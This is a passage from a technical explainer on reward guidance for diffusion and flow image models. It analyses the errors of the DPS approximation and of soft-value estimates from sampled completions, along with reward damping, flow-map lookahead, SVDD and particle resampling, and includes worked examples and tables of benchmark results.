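| 4 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 3.42 | 3.28 |
| 0.1 | 3.77 | 7.60 |

At β = 1 the expansion accounts for only half of the second gap. Its close match at β = 0.25 is a coincidence, because the expansion changes from too low to too high as β decreases. By β = 0.1 it exceeds 4, the largest available reward and therefore an upper bound on any soft value.

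Adding more terms doesn't correct the two-term formula at β = 1. The next two terms bring the total to 1.89 and then 2.33, and at this state the full series converges only for β above about 1.04. The error comes from a rare output with a large reward, whose effect a mean and a variance describe poorly. If the rewards of the possible outputs followed a Gaussian distribution, the two-term formula would be exact at every β.

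It's hard to tell which regime a real image model is in. In theory, β sets the guidance strength, but Kim tunes the strength separately for each reward, as is common. For DPS on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Kim chose a strength of 100 for the preference model HPSv2 and 0.3 for the aesthetic predictor. Part of this difference comes from the scales of the two scores, which average about 0.29 and 5.3 for unguided images. We can't tell from a tuned strength which β the sampler is effectively using, or whether the rewards vary little compared with that β.

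### From wrong values to wrong gradients

Guidance uses only gradients, so it is unaffected by an error in V_t that is the same at every state of a given noise level. For example, with a linear reward and Gaussian data, the second gap does not depend on x_t, so DPS underestimates the value but gets the gradient exactly right. Conversely, in the hump row of the table, the two gaps nearly cancel at x_t = −0.55, so the value is off by only 0.01, but the gradient is off by a factor of two.

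Tuning the guidance strength can't make up for the missing second gap either. With the linear reward at t = 0.5, the DPS gradient is 1.44 at both x_t = −0.55 and x_t = +0.55. The exact gradient is 3.03 at the first state but only 0.39 at the second, where +1 already has probability 0.9 and there is little left to gain. Matching the exact gradient would therefore require guidance about twice as strong at the first state and roughly a quarter as strong at the second.

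To see where the errors in the gradient come from, start with how the posterior changes as x_t moves. Bayes' rule gives

log p(x_0 | x_t) = log p(x_0) − ‖x_t − a_t x_0‖²/(2s_t²) − log p_t(x_t) + constant

Differentiate with respect to x_t and use Tweedie's formula for ∇ log p_t. The terms in x_t cancel, which leaves

∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = (a_t/s_t²)(x_0 − m)

A small move of the noisy state thus makes the clean samples that lie in that direction from m more likely and those on the other side less likely. The expected reward is the sum of r(x_0) p(x_0 | x_t) over clean samples, so its gradient is the average of r(x_0) times this expression:

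∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = (a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t)

This is the covariance identity from the previous section. It does not contain the reward's gradient, so the reward can be a step function or a docking program. The covariance depends on whether the possible outputs in some direction have higher rewards than the others.

The same identity describes the denoiser. Use one coordinate of x_0 as the "reward", then repeat for every coordinate. The result is the Jacobian of the denoised mean, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to x_t:

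D_t = (a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0 | x_t)

DPS multiplies the reward gradient ∇r(m) by this matrix when it backpropagates through the denoiser. The matrix is large in directions where the possible outputs still differ and zero where they agree, so the multiplication removes changes that are no longer possible given the noisy state.

FlowChef, an image-guidance method, and QGF, a method for robot policies, avoid this compute-heavy multiplication by replacing D_t with the identity matrix. Kim shows that, for a linear reward with gradient w, this leaves an error of (I − D_t)w. The error approaches w at pure noise, where the true gradient is zero because x_t carries no information about x_0. However, Kim also notes that, according to the QGF paper, including the Jacobian D_t made results worse in offline reinforcement learning experiments.

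Now let r_lin be the linear approximation to the reward at m, that is, r_lin(x_0) = r(m) + ∇r(m)·(x_0 − m). Multiplying D_t by ∇r(m) gives the covariance of x_0 with r_lin. We can rewrite the exact soft-value gradient in the same form, since the tilted denoised mean is an average with weights exp((r − V_t)/β). The three gradients then differ only in what stands next to x_0:

- DPS: ∇r(m) with respect to x_t = (a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0, r_lin | x_t)
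- Expected reward: ∇E[r | x_t] = (a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0, r | x_t)
- Soft value: ∇V_t = (a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0, β exp((r − V_t)/β) | x_t)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Kim's formula for the DPS error:

∇r(m) − ∇E[r | x_t] = −(a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0, r − r_lin | x_t)

DPS misses whatever part of the reward is not linear across the posterior. In the one-pixel model, the reward is a step whose tangent at −0.8 is flat, so DPS misses the whole reward. Kim's formula targets the expected reward, and the third line adds what that leaves out. Even when r is linear, its exponential is not, so replacing r with its exponential can change the covariance with x_0 a lot.

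These formulas assume an exact denoiser, and text-to-image models measurably depart from one. The Jacobian of a true denoised mean is proportional to a covariance matrix, so it must be symmetric. Kim found that the Jacobian is strongly asymmetric in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with classifier-free guidance. The guided prediction is therefore not exactly the posterior mean of any distribution, and DPS has an additional error in this setting that neither Jensen gap describes.

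### Why high noise is the hard part

The error formula contains the factor a_t/s_t², which shrinks toward zero as the noise grows, so one might expect the error to shrink with it. The sampler undoes this factor. To apply a gradient g, it shifts the denoised mean by (s_t²/(a_t β)) g. The error in the shifted mean, compared with guidance by the expected reward, is then

−Cov(x_0, r − r_lin | x_t)/β

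which depends on the posterior alone.

Near the end of sampling, the posterior covers a small neighbourhood of similar images. A smooth reward is almost linear over a small enough neighbourhood, so r − r_lin is close to zero. The rewards of those images also vary little compared with β, so the second gap is also small. At high noise, the posterior can contain different compositions, and the slope of the reward at their average may be unrelated to which of them scores best. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024), which proposes another sampler for inverse problems, also warns that the DPS approximation can become inaccurate near the noisiest steps.

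Kim checked the prediction on a two-dimensional mixture of three Gaussian clusters, where the exact gradient can be computed. The reward was the similarity between small embedding vectors, a simplified version of how CLIP scores an image. As the noise increased, the DPS gradient pointed further away from the exact one. The finished samples in the rewarded cluster also bunched up near its centre instead of covering it. Bad starting noise can't explain this, because every run started from the exact noised target at t = 0.9. Weak guidance can't explain it either, because raising the strength to 16 times its theoretical value brought the samples no closer to the target. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the exact gradient is unknown, a DPS step at high noise raised the reward less than half as much as one at low noise.

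The analysis so far has treated r as a given function defined everywhere, but real preference models learn only from finished pictures, and the denoised mean at high noise is a blurry average of many pictures. The training data don't determine the score of such an average. The step, the line and the hump are all legitimate ways to assign scores between real outputs, and a neural network will still output some score there. That may explain the bias toward cartoonish early estimates described earlier.

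Blur harms guidance when it changes some images' scores more than others, since lowering every score by the same amount would leave the gradient unchanged. Following the gradient can then raise r(m) by making the average look crisper or more saturated, without making high-reward outputs more likely. This probably hurts gradients more than rankings, because a gradient points toward whatever raises the network's score, even where that score is wrong.

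A common response is to guide only late in sampling. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot control, where the model generates an action instead of an image and a critic network estimates the action's long-term reward. The sampler follows the base model through the noisy steps and applies guidance only in the last few, where the denoised action is plausible enough for the critic to evaluate. The method also fixes the length of each guided step to match the sampler's usual noise, and it discards the critic's highest estimates before averaging the rest.

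Applying guidance late in sampling avoids the worst estimates, but by then the coarse structure of the output is already fixed. In the one-pixel model at t = 0.1, a sample moving toward −1 is near x_t = −0.9. The posterior probability of +1 there is about 10^−70, so even the exact gradient can no longer redirect the sample to +1.

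## How accurate are estimates from sampled completions?

A completion is a single outcome drawn from the posterior p(x_0 | x_t), so scoring it avoids the blur of the denoised mean. Several completions also show how much the reward varies between outcomes. If a sampler draws K completions of x_t and they score r_1, …, r_K, it can estimate the soft value as

V̂_K = β log[(1/K) Σ exp(r_k/β)]

This formula replaces the posterior average in the definition of V_t with an average over K draws. The estimate approaches V_t as K grows, but each completion takes extra computation, so samplers usually use only a few.

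### Bias and variance

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of exp(V_t/β). But because the logarithm is concave, an average that is too low lowers V̂_K more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it. V̂_K therefore underestimates V_t on average.

With one completion, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the estimate V̂_1 equals the reward r_1. Its average is the expected reward, so its bias is the entire second Jensen gap. Using more completions raises the average estimate toward the soft value.

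For large K, we can work out the errors by expanding the logarithm. Let W = exp(r(x_0)/β), and let c² be the variance of W under the posterior divided by the square of its mean. The average of K draws then has relative variance c²/K. Using log(1 + δ) ≈ δ − δ²/2 gives

bias ≈ −β c²/(2K)  and  variance ≈ β² c²/K

The number c² is zero when all possible outputs have the same reward, and large when a few rare outputs account for most of the average.

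In the one-pixel example at x_t = −0.55, the completion is +1 (reward 4) with probability 0.1 and −1 (reward 0) with probability 0.9. At β = 1, W is either 54.6 or 1, and c² is 6.4. The true soft value is 1.85.

| K | Chance that no completion is +1 | Average estimate | Bias | Bias from the formula | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.40 | −1.45 | −3.20 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.80 | 1.32 |
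| 16 | 19% | 1.57 | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 1.80 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.34 |

Individual estimates vary widely, which the averages don't show. With four completions, the estimate is exactly 0 about two-thirds of the time and at least 2.67 otherwise, so it is never close to 1.85.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose another noisy state always leads to a reward of 1, so its soft value is 1 and any number of completions estimates it exactly. Our state has the higher soft value, but with K = 4 its estimate is lower 66% of the time. Small batches of completions therefore favour states with a certain reward over states with a small chance of a very high one.

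A smaller β makes the underestimation worse. At β = 0.25, the soft value of our state is 3.42. The chance of missing +1 with four completions is still 66%, but each miss now underestimates the value by 3.42 instead of 1.85, and the average estimate is 1.27. The large-K formula gives a bias of only −0.28, compared with the actual −2.16. The formula assumes small relative errors, but when a batch misses the good outcome, its average inside the logarithm is too small by a factor of almost a million.

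When rewards vary continuously, lowering β also shifts the weight onto rarer outputs. If the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation τ, then c² = exp(τ²/β²) − 1. Reducing the leading bias to a tenth of β takes about 9 completions when τ = β, 270 when τ = 2β and 40,000 when τ = 3β. As β approaches 0, V̂_K becomes the best reward among the K completions, while the soft value becomes the best reward reachable from the state.

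### From completions to gradients

Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, give two ways to estimate the gradient of the soft value from completions. One uses only the completions' scores. It takes the earlier formula for ∇V_t and replaces the tilted denoised mean with a weighted average of completions:

∇V_t ≈ β (a_t/s_t²) (Σ w_k x_0^(k) − E[x_0 | x_t]),  with w_k = exp(r_k/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

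This works for a docking program or any other reward without gradients, but it needs at least two completions. A single completion gets weight 1 whatever its reward, and over repeated draws it averages to the ordinary denoised mean, so the estimate is just noise around zero. In the one-pixel example, where the exact gradient is 3.03, the estimate averages 0.91 with four completions and 2.4 with sixteen.

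The other method differentiates the reward. It treats each completion as a function of x_t and random noise, holds the noise fixed, and backpropagates from the reward to x_t. The estimate is Σ w_k ∇r(x_0^(k)), where each gradient is with respect to x_t. If the reward and the sampler are smooth, the estimate from one completion equals the gradient of the expected reward on average. As the number of completions grows, this average approaches the gradient of the soft value.

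The backpropagated estimate can be wrong when the smoothness assumption fails. In the one-pixel model, a completion jumps between −1 and +1 as x_t changes and is constant between jumps. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the backpropagated estimate is zero for every reward and every K, even though the exact gradient is 3.03.

Holderrieth and colleagues prove in *Diamond Maps* that V̂_K and its backpropagated gradient are consistent, meaning they approach the exact values as K grows. Both are biased at a fixed K.

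### What the bias does over a whole run

An error at one noisy state is a poor guide to the error in the finished images, because later steps can correct it or add to it. Dandapanthula and Boffi track the errors through to the final samples in a case they can solve exactly. The base model produces a Gaussian distribution with variance σ, the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which peaks at a, and λ = 1/β. The sampler is deterministic except for the fresh completions it draws at every step to estimate the gradient.

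When each step estimates the gradient from fresh draws, the random errors average out as the step size goes to zero, under some regularity conditions, and the sampler follows the average gradient. The bias remains because it is present at every step. Some of the noise also remains in practice, because real samplers guide only a limited number of steps.

For this model the average gradient has a simple form. The posterior at each noisy state is Gaussian, with the denoised mean m as its centre and a variance v_t that does not depend on x_t. Up to constants, the estimates are

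- DPS: r(m) = −(m − a)²
- Expected reward: −(m − a)² − v_t
- Soft value: −(m − a)² / (1 + 2λv_t)

The first two differ only by v_t, which is the same for every state at a given noise level. DPS and one-completion guidance therefore have the same average gradient here, and drawing a real completion doesn't improve it over scoring the average completion. Both gradients are too large by a factor of 1 + 2λv_t. When λσ = 1, that factor falls from 3 at pure noise to 1 at the end of denoising.

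The finished samples are Gaussian too. With λ = 1 and σ = 1 they come out as follows:

| Guidance | Distance the mean moves toward the peak | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| Exact tilt | 67% | 0.33 |
| One completion, or DPS | 108% | 0.14 |

One-completion guidance moves the mean past the peak of the reward. The guidance is too strong early on, so it brings the denoised mean near the peak too soon. The deterministic base sampler then keeps pushing the denoised mean outward from the centre of the data as the noise falls, and later guidance only partly pulls it back.

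One-completion guidance also bunches the samples too closely together, and this gets worse quickly as λ grows. Its samples have variance σ exp(−2λσ), whereas samples from the exact tilt have variance σ/(1 + 2λσ). At λ = 5 and σ = 1, these variances are about 0.00005 and 0.09.

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, a term that usually refers to a sampler exploiting flaws in a learned reward. Here the reward is a simple parabola without such flaws, so the estimator alone causes the collapse.

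More completions help slowly, at least according to their theorem. Finished samples from K-completion guidance can be paired with those from one-completion guidance so that no pair is further apart than C √(log K), where C depends on λ and σ but not on the number of dimensions. The proof uses the fact that each completion is m plus Gaussian noise. In any direction, a weighted average of K noise draws cannot lie further out than the most extreme draw, which is on average at most about √(2 log K) standard deviations away.

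Going from 8 completions to 64 raises √(log K) only from 1.44 to 2.04. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that removing the bias takes exponentially many completions. That follows if the distance between the one-completion result and the exact tilt is large relative to C. If the distance is small, the bound doesn't rule out quick improvement. In their simulation of a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 0.5 in each direction and λ = 3, extra completions did not help.

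### Reward damping

In the Gaussian case we know by what factor the gradient is too large, so we can divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant λ with a schedule, which in our time convention is

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t),  with v_t = σt² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ)

They call this reward damping. For λ = σ = 1, it applies a third of the nominal strength at pure noise, half at t = 0.5 and all of it at the end. With one completion per step, it recovers the exact tilt for any Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and it adds no computation.

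A smaller constant λ can't do the same. In the example above, reducing λ to 0.55 would give the correct variance of 0.33, but the mean would then move 77% of the way to the peak instead of 67%.

Real image distributions are not Gaussian and have no single variance, so in practice σ has to be tuned. Damping then means guiding more gently at high noise, where estimates are also least reliable (see the previous section). But this unreliability is not the reason for the Gaussian correction, which would be needed even if the reward model scored every image perfectly.

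### Choosing between distant modes

With several separate clusters of good outputs, the sampler also has to choose a cluster. Dandapanthula and Boffi study a base model that is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on the positive side and one equally far on the negative side. The reward is −R for negative outputs and 0 otherwise. The share of finished samples on the correct side is

- 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) under the exact tilt
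- 1/2 under backpropagated K-completion guidance, for any finite K
- 1 − 2^(−n) when one runs that guided sampler n times and keeps the output with the highest reward (best-of-n)

With λR = 5, the exact share is 99.3%. In simulations at this setting, guidance using one completion gave 50.2%, and best-of-n gave 74% with two runs and 99.6% with eight.

The middle result supports only limited conclusions because the reward is flat on both sides of zero. The reward's gradient is therefore zero wherever a completion could land, which makes the guided sampler identical to the unguided one. The score-only estimator avoids this problem by comparing the rewards of completions on the two sides. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step reward with a smooth bump on the positive side, one-completion guidance did favour the correct mode.

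For smooth rewards, exact guidance and one-completion guidance differ in how strongly a distant mode attracts the sampler. Under exact guidance, the pull grows exponentially with the mode's reward. Under one-completion guidance, it grows only linearly on average, which is far too weak. This is because the average one-completion gradient is the gradient of the expected reward, to which a distant mode contributes in proportion to its probability times its reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi slightly overstate the problem when they argue that a distant mode has a negligible effect however high its reward, on the grounds that completions usually land in the nearest mode.

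In a test on a two-dimensional checkerboard, the base model sampled uniformly from 18 squares, and the reward was a smooth bump near the middle, with λ = 10. The total variance of the samples was 0.46 under the exact tilt, 1.93 when the value was estimated from one completion, and 1.40 with eight. Too many samples stayed in squares far from the reward, whereas on the single Gaussian, using too few completions made the samples bunch up.

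Best-of-n can choose between modes because it scores finished outputs from different starting noises. But it isn't designed to sample from the tilted distribution. In the two-mode example, it picks the better mode with the correct probability only when 2^n = 1 + e^(λR), which gives n ≈ 7 for λR = 5. With larger n, it picks the better mode too often.

### How to draw a completion

Everything so far assumed that completions come from the posterior. The direct way to sample one is to start the stochastic sampler at x_t and run it to the end with fresh noise at each step. Potaptchik and colleagues point out that many noise schedules produce the right distribution of images overall, but they use the memoryless schedule described earlier to get the right distribution of endpoints from a given x_t.

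Estimating soft values from sampled completions takes a lot of computation. In a 50-step sampler that draws eight completions at every step, the completions alone require about 9,800 network calls per image. Using fewer, longer steps for the completions makes them blurry, because stochastic samplers need many steps to be accurate.

*GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to draw posterior samples with a deterministic sampler, which needs fewer steps than a stochastic one. The base model's usual deterministic sampler can't produce varied samples because it always reaches the same endpoint from a given x_t. The new method instead starts a second noisy state y from pure Gaussian noise and denoises it while x_t stays fixed, so different starting noise gives a different completion.

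At each inner step, the sampler needs the average clean image given both x_t and y. The base network accepts only one noisy image, but two noisy versions of the same image can be merged into one. Let u be the current noise level of y. The steps are:

1. Compute the signal-to-noise ratio of each state, a_t²/s_t² for x_t and a_u²/s_u² for y.
2. Average x_t/a_t and y/a_u, weighting each by its ratio. The result is a less noisy version of the same clean image, and its ratio is the sum of the two.
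3. Find the noise level t* whose ratio equals this sum, multiply the average by a_(t*), and give it to the base network along with t*.
4. Use the network's output as the denoised mean, and move y one deterministic step toward clean data.

For example, under the flow schedule, two noisy states at t = 0.5 each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Merging them gives a state with a ratio of 2, so t* ≈ 0.41. The merged state keeps all the information about x_0 in the two originals, so denoising it with an exact denoiser and small enough steps gives exact posterior samples. The base model needs no retraining.

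In *GLASS Flows*, Holderrieth, Singer and their co-workers compared the inner deterministic sampler with stochastic simulation on ImageNet. They added noise to images, drew completions with between 2 and 50 steps, and measured image quality. The deterministic sampler gave better images at equal numbers of steps. With few steps, its value estimates also correlated more strongly with a reference value. The reference was a log-average over 200 completions, so it has the downward bias described above, though much less than an estimate from a few completions would have.

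The same construction can sample a partly denoised state instead of a finished image, which helps with particle resampling. Holderrieth and colleagues tested this on FLUX with eight particles and 400 network calls per image. The average ImageReward score was 1.19 with ordinary stochastic steps and 1.37 with deterministic inner steps that target the same transition probabilities, so the gain came entirely from more accurate simulation. Picking the best of eight ordinary deterministic runs scored 1.31, which shows that numerical error in the stochastic steps had cancelled out the benefit of resampling.

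### One-step posterior samplers

The inner sampler still needs several network calls per completion. A flow map is a network trained to jump along a deterministic sampling path in one call. Both *Diamond Maps* and *Meta Flow Maps* train such a network on the inner paths. Given x_t, the noise level and a fresh noise vector, the flow map returns a completion. It also makes backpropagation practical, since the gradient passes through one call instead of a long chain of them.

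Training can start from an existing model, with the inner sampler of *GLASS Flows* as the teacher. Potaptchik and colleagues also show how to train from data alone. They make two independently noised copies of a clean image and use one as x_t and the other as the inner state. Given the first copy, the original image is a draw from the posterior, so the network can learn the conditional sampling path without simulating anything. A further loss term trains the network to make long jumps that match the result of many short steps.

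In their ImageNet samples, four completions of the same noisy image differ visibly at t = 0.8, but at t = 0.6 they are almost identical to one another and to the original. Completions of a complex image therefore seem to be informative mainly at high noise, where the denoised mean is also least accurate. Potaptchik and colleagues report that a single run steered with their sampler beat the best of 1,000 unguided images on several rewards.

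Holderrieth and colleagues tested their one-step sampler on restoring ImageNet pictures that had lost most of their resolution. It gave a better trade-off between quality and computation than DPS. Adding sampling steps soon stopped helping, but using the same number of model calls for more completions kept improving the results.

Both approaches inherit the errors of their networks, and one-step models still produce somewhat worse images than the models they learned from. Even with a perfect sampler, the estimates become extremely noisy if the base model almost never produces high-reward outputs, because the sampled completions will almost never include one.

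### Looking ahead with a deterministic flow map

Ordinary flow maps are already available for several large image models. They follow the base model's deterministic path, so from x_t they return one sharp image in one call. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) scores this endpoint instead of the denoised mean. The endpoint resembles a finished picture even when x_t is very noisy, so the reward model can evaluate it much earlier in sampling. This helps with detailed requests, such as a clock that shows exactly 4:45, for which a vision-language model provides the reward.

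But one endpoint can't represent a posterior. In the one-pixel model, the deterministic path from x_t = −0.55 ends at −1, so the lookahead value is 0 and leaves out the 10% chance of reaching +1. From x_t = +0.55, the path ends at +1 and the value is 4, close to the true 3.90. The estimated value is a step function of x_t, with zero gradient on either side of the jump. The flow map avoids the denoised mean's problem of scoring unrealistic images, but it still doesn't account for the spread of outcomes.

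Sabour and colleagues prove that guidance with this lookahead does not, on its own, sample from the tilted distribution. They correct it by weighting each run. They multiply the lookahead reward by a factor that rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the end, and the logarithm of the weight is the lookahead reward integrated over the run. The formula is this simple because the endpoint stays the same along a deterministic path, so only the factor changes the scaled reward. With these weights, averages over many runs converge to the averages under the tilted distribution, even though the value estimate is crude.

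Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a related method without weights, flow map reward guidance, on their Gaussian example. With λ = σ = 1, the method moves the mean 96% of the way to the peak and reduces the variance to 0.002, while the exact tilt moves the mean 67% of the way and gives a variance of 0.33. The mean never overshoots, but the samples collapse more than with one completion. Some of the difference comes from how the method scales its guidance at each noise level, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of using a deterministic endpoint.

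### Tests on FLUX

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using a Diamond Map to draw completions. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance turned the whole picture blue, including a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and made the sweater and background blue. With a reward for brightness inside a circle, undamped guidance brightened the area by removing the welder that the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder.

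These comparisons use a few pictures per prompt and no numerical measure of how close each method stayed to the base model. They also test the Gaussian formula only indirectly, because the experiments rescaled every gradient to the same length, guided only five steps, and used different values of λ for the methods being compared. Still, the comparisons suggest that weaker guidance early in sampling avoids some obvious failures about as well as using eight completions per step.

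In one quantitative test, the prompt described a diner with a neon sign that reads ECLIPSE. The reward was based on a vision-language model's answer to whether the sign was clearly legible. The table gives each method's average probability of "yes" over 20 images, and the expected result of picking the best of 4 or 16.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
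| One completion | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight completions | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One completion, damped | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Guidance with one completion lowered the reward it was meant to increase. With eight completions, the score only returned to the unguided level, and each image took 37–76 seconds. The advantage of damping over no guidance was within the margin of error. For this reward, generating four unguided images and keeping the best worked better than any of the gradients, scoring 0.89 and taking 28–60 seconds in total.

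Holderrieth and colleagues obtained better results from guidance on a different version of FLUX, distilled into an ordinary flow map. They had no one-step posterior sampler for this model, so their method, Weighted Diamond Maps, generates completions by adding noise to x_t and then applying the flow map. Different noise samples lead to different images. These images do not follow the posterior, so the method gives more weight to those that could plausibly have produced x_t, by adding −‖x_t − a_t x_0‖²/(2s_t²) to the reward along with terms that depend on the score. With the full weights, the gradient estimate is consistent.

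The guidance combined four rewards (ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP), and the evaluation used GenEval, a separate test of prompt-following similar to GenEval2.

| Method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX flow map, unguided | 0.57 | 11 |
| Flow-map guidance (one deterministic endpoint) | 0.737 | 46 |
| Best of 64 | 0.748 | 703 |
| Weighted Diamond Maps, 64 completions | 0.785 | 483 |

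Weighted Diamond Maps scored highest and took less time than best-of-64. Flow-map guidance achieved most of the improvement in a tenth of the time, but its score fell with more steps. Weighted Diamond Maps kept improving with more completions, which Holderrieth and colleagues attribute to a more accurate estimate of the gradient.

That explanation is hard to confirm, because the high-resolution version does not use the weights from the proof. The correction terms grow with the number of dimensions and would outweigh the reward, so Holderrieth and colleagues weight the images by reward alone and rescale each part of the gradient to the same length. The consistency proof does not cover this version, so adding completions is not guaranteed to bring it closer to the exact gradient. More completions also enlarge the pool of finished images, which reaches 640 with ten guided steps and 64 completions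 each. The method returns the highest-scoring image it generates at any point, so some of the gain from more completions may come from choosing among more images.

On SANA-Sprint, a faster model that generates an image in a fifth of a second, the method raised GenEval from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds, while best-of-n reached 0.79 in 15 seconds. Four completions per step gave the best trade-off there, and adding more helped less than it had on FLUX.

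## How can sampling use an estimated value without gradients?

A docking program returns a score but no gradient, and a model that generates DNA works with discrete letters. A sampler can still use a value estimate V̂_t, because the optimal step only requires favouring next states with higher values. The base model can propose next states, and the sampler can choose among them by their estimated values.

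### Soft value-based decoding

Li, Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SVDD in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*. At each noisy state x_t, the sampler does the following:

1. Draw M candidates for x_(t−1) from the base model's step.
2. Estimate the value of each candidate and give it the weight exp(V̂_(t−1)/β).
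3. Keep one candidate, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and discard the others.

The sampler chooses its starting noise in the same way. If V̂ is the denoised-mean estimate, each candidate needs one call to the denoiser and one to the reward. With M = 20, an image therefore takes about 20 times as many network calls as usual, but no backward passes.

The algorithm can err because V̂ may be wrong and because M is finite. The example with next states L and R shows these two effects separately. L always has value 0. The base model moves to R with probability 0.2, and the optimal step at β = 1 moves there with probability 0.87. The table gives the probability that SVDD moves to R.

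| Value that SVDD uses for R | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 20 | Unlimited M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value, 3.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Expected reward, 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Denoised-mean estimate with the hump reward, 6 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any positive value, with temperature 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Using more candidates brings the step closer to the one defined by the estimated soft value, which is the optimal step if the estimate is exact and the wrong step otherwise.

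### Which value does SVDD use?

Despite the name, neither version of SVDD estimates the soft value. SVDD-MC (for Monte Carlo) runs the base model many times, records the noisy states along the way, and trains a network to predict the final reward from each state. Because the training loss is squared error, the network learns the expected reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t]. Li and colleagues note that fitting exp(r/β) instead would give the soft value, but they advise against it because exp(r/β) becomes extremely large when β is small.

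SVDD-PM (for posterior mean) requires no additional training and uses the denoised-mean estimate. It therefore has both Jensen gaps, while a perfectly trained SVDD-MC has only the second.

The 2024 experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with M = 20 for images. For molecules, DNA and RNA, they used other diffusion models with M = 10. Li and colleagues gave best-of-N about the same amount of computation as SVDD. These are the median rewards for four of the tasks:

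| Reward | Base model | Best-of-N | DPS | Particle resampling | SVDD-MC | SVDD-PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 6.02 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
| Compressibility (minus file size in kB) | −101.4 | −71.2 | −60.1 | −59.7 | −54.3 | −51.1 |
| Docking to the protein Parp1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 7.35 | 6.90 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| Predicted activity of DNA enhancers | 0.12 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 4.28 | 5.07 | 5.35 |

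SVDD clearly beats best-of-N on three of these tasks, but leads by only 0.03 on the aesthetic score. SVDD-MC, the version with fewer theoretical errors, does not reliably beat the other version. It barely improves on the base model's aesthetic score, presumably because its network learned to predict that score poorly. It does better on docking, perhaps because the other version scores an average of several molecules, which is often not a molecule, so its docking score is a poor guide.

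On all four docking targets, particle resampling had a lower median than the unguided model. A working implementation should at least match the unguided model, so these results are weak evidence about particle methods in general.

### What temperature 0 changes

All the SVDD results above use temperature 0, so the sampler always keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value. These results therefore test reward maximisation. They don't show whether SVDD can sample from a tilted distribution, for two reasons.

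First, no positive β defines a target to compare the samples with. In the limit β = 0, the target is a single best output, so a sampler could score higher in the table by producing the same image every time.

Second, M replaces β in controlling how far sampling can move from the base model. If no two candidates tie, keeping the best of M gives each step a KL divergence of log M − (M − 1)/M from the base step, which is 2.05 for M = 20. Over 50 steps this adds up to about 100, an upper limit on the divergence of the finished images. Choosing the best of 20 finished images gives a total divergence of only 2.05. SVDD can therefore move much further from the base model than best-of-N with the same number of candidates, and the algorithm does not limit this movement to what a chosen β would allow.

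### Particle resampling corrects its own errors

A particle sampler runs N noisy states, called particles, side by side. At each step it does the following:

1. Move every particle with the base model's step.
2. Give each particle the weight exp((V̂_(t−1)(x_(t−1)) − V̂_t(x_t))/β).
3. Draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Some particles are copied and others disappear.

The weight depends on how much a particle's estimated value has risen since the previous step. When we multiply the weights along a whole run, the intermediate estimates cancel, just as the exact values did for the optimal steps. If the sampler also weights the starting noise by exp(V̂_T/β) and uses the true reward at the last step, so that V̂_0 = r, the product is

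exp(V̂_T(x_T)/β) × exp((r(x_0) − V̂_T(x_T))/β) = exp(r(x_0)/β)

This is the weight that the tilted distribution requires, and it does not depend on V̂ at any noisy state. As N grows, the finished particles therefore converge to the tilted distribution even if the intermediate values are wrong. Inaccurate values increase the variance, so the sampler needs more particles to reach a given accuracy.

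The L and R example shows this correction. Suppose the sampler uses the expected reward as its estimate, so V̂ is 2 at R and 0 at L. With unlimited particles, the first resampling puts 65% of them at R, instead of the correct 87%. Half of the particles at R then reach +1, where the reward is 4, and get a weight of e^(4−2) = 7.4. The other half reach −1 and get a weight of e^(0−2) = 0.14, while all particles from L get a weight of 1. After the second resampling, 86% of the particles are at +1, which is the correct share.

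With the same values and unlimited candidates, SVDD ends at +1 in only 64% of runs. A run that reaches L chooses only among successors of L, so it cannot account for R being better than its estimate. Giving each run a weight could correct this. At every step, the weight would be multiplied by the average of exp(V̂_(t−1)/β) over the candidates, divided by exp(V̂_t/β) for the current state. Averages over many weighted runs would then be correct, but SVDD discards the information needed for the weights.

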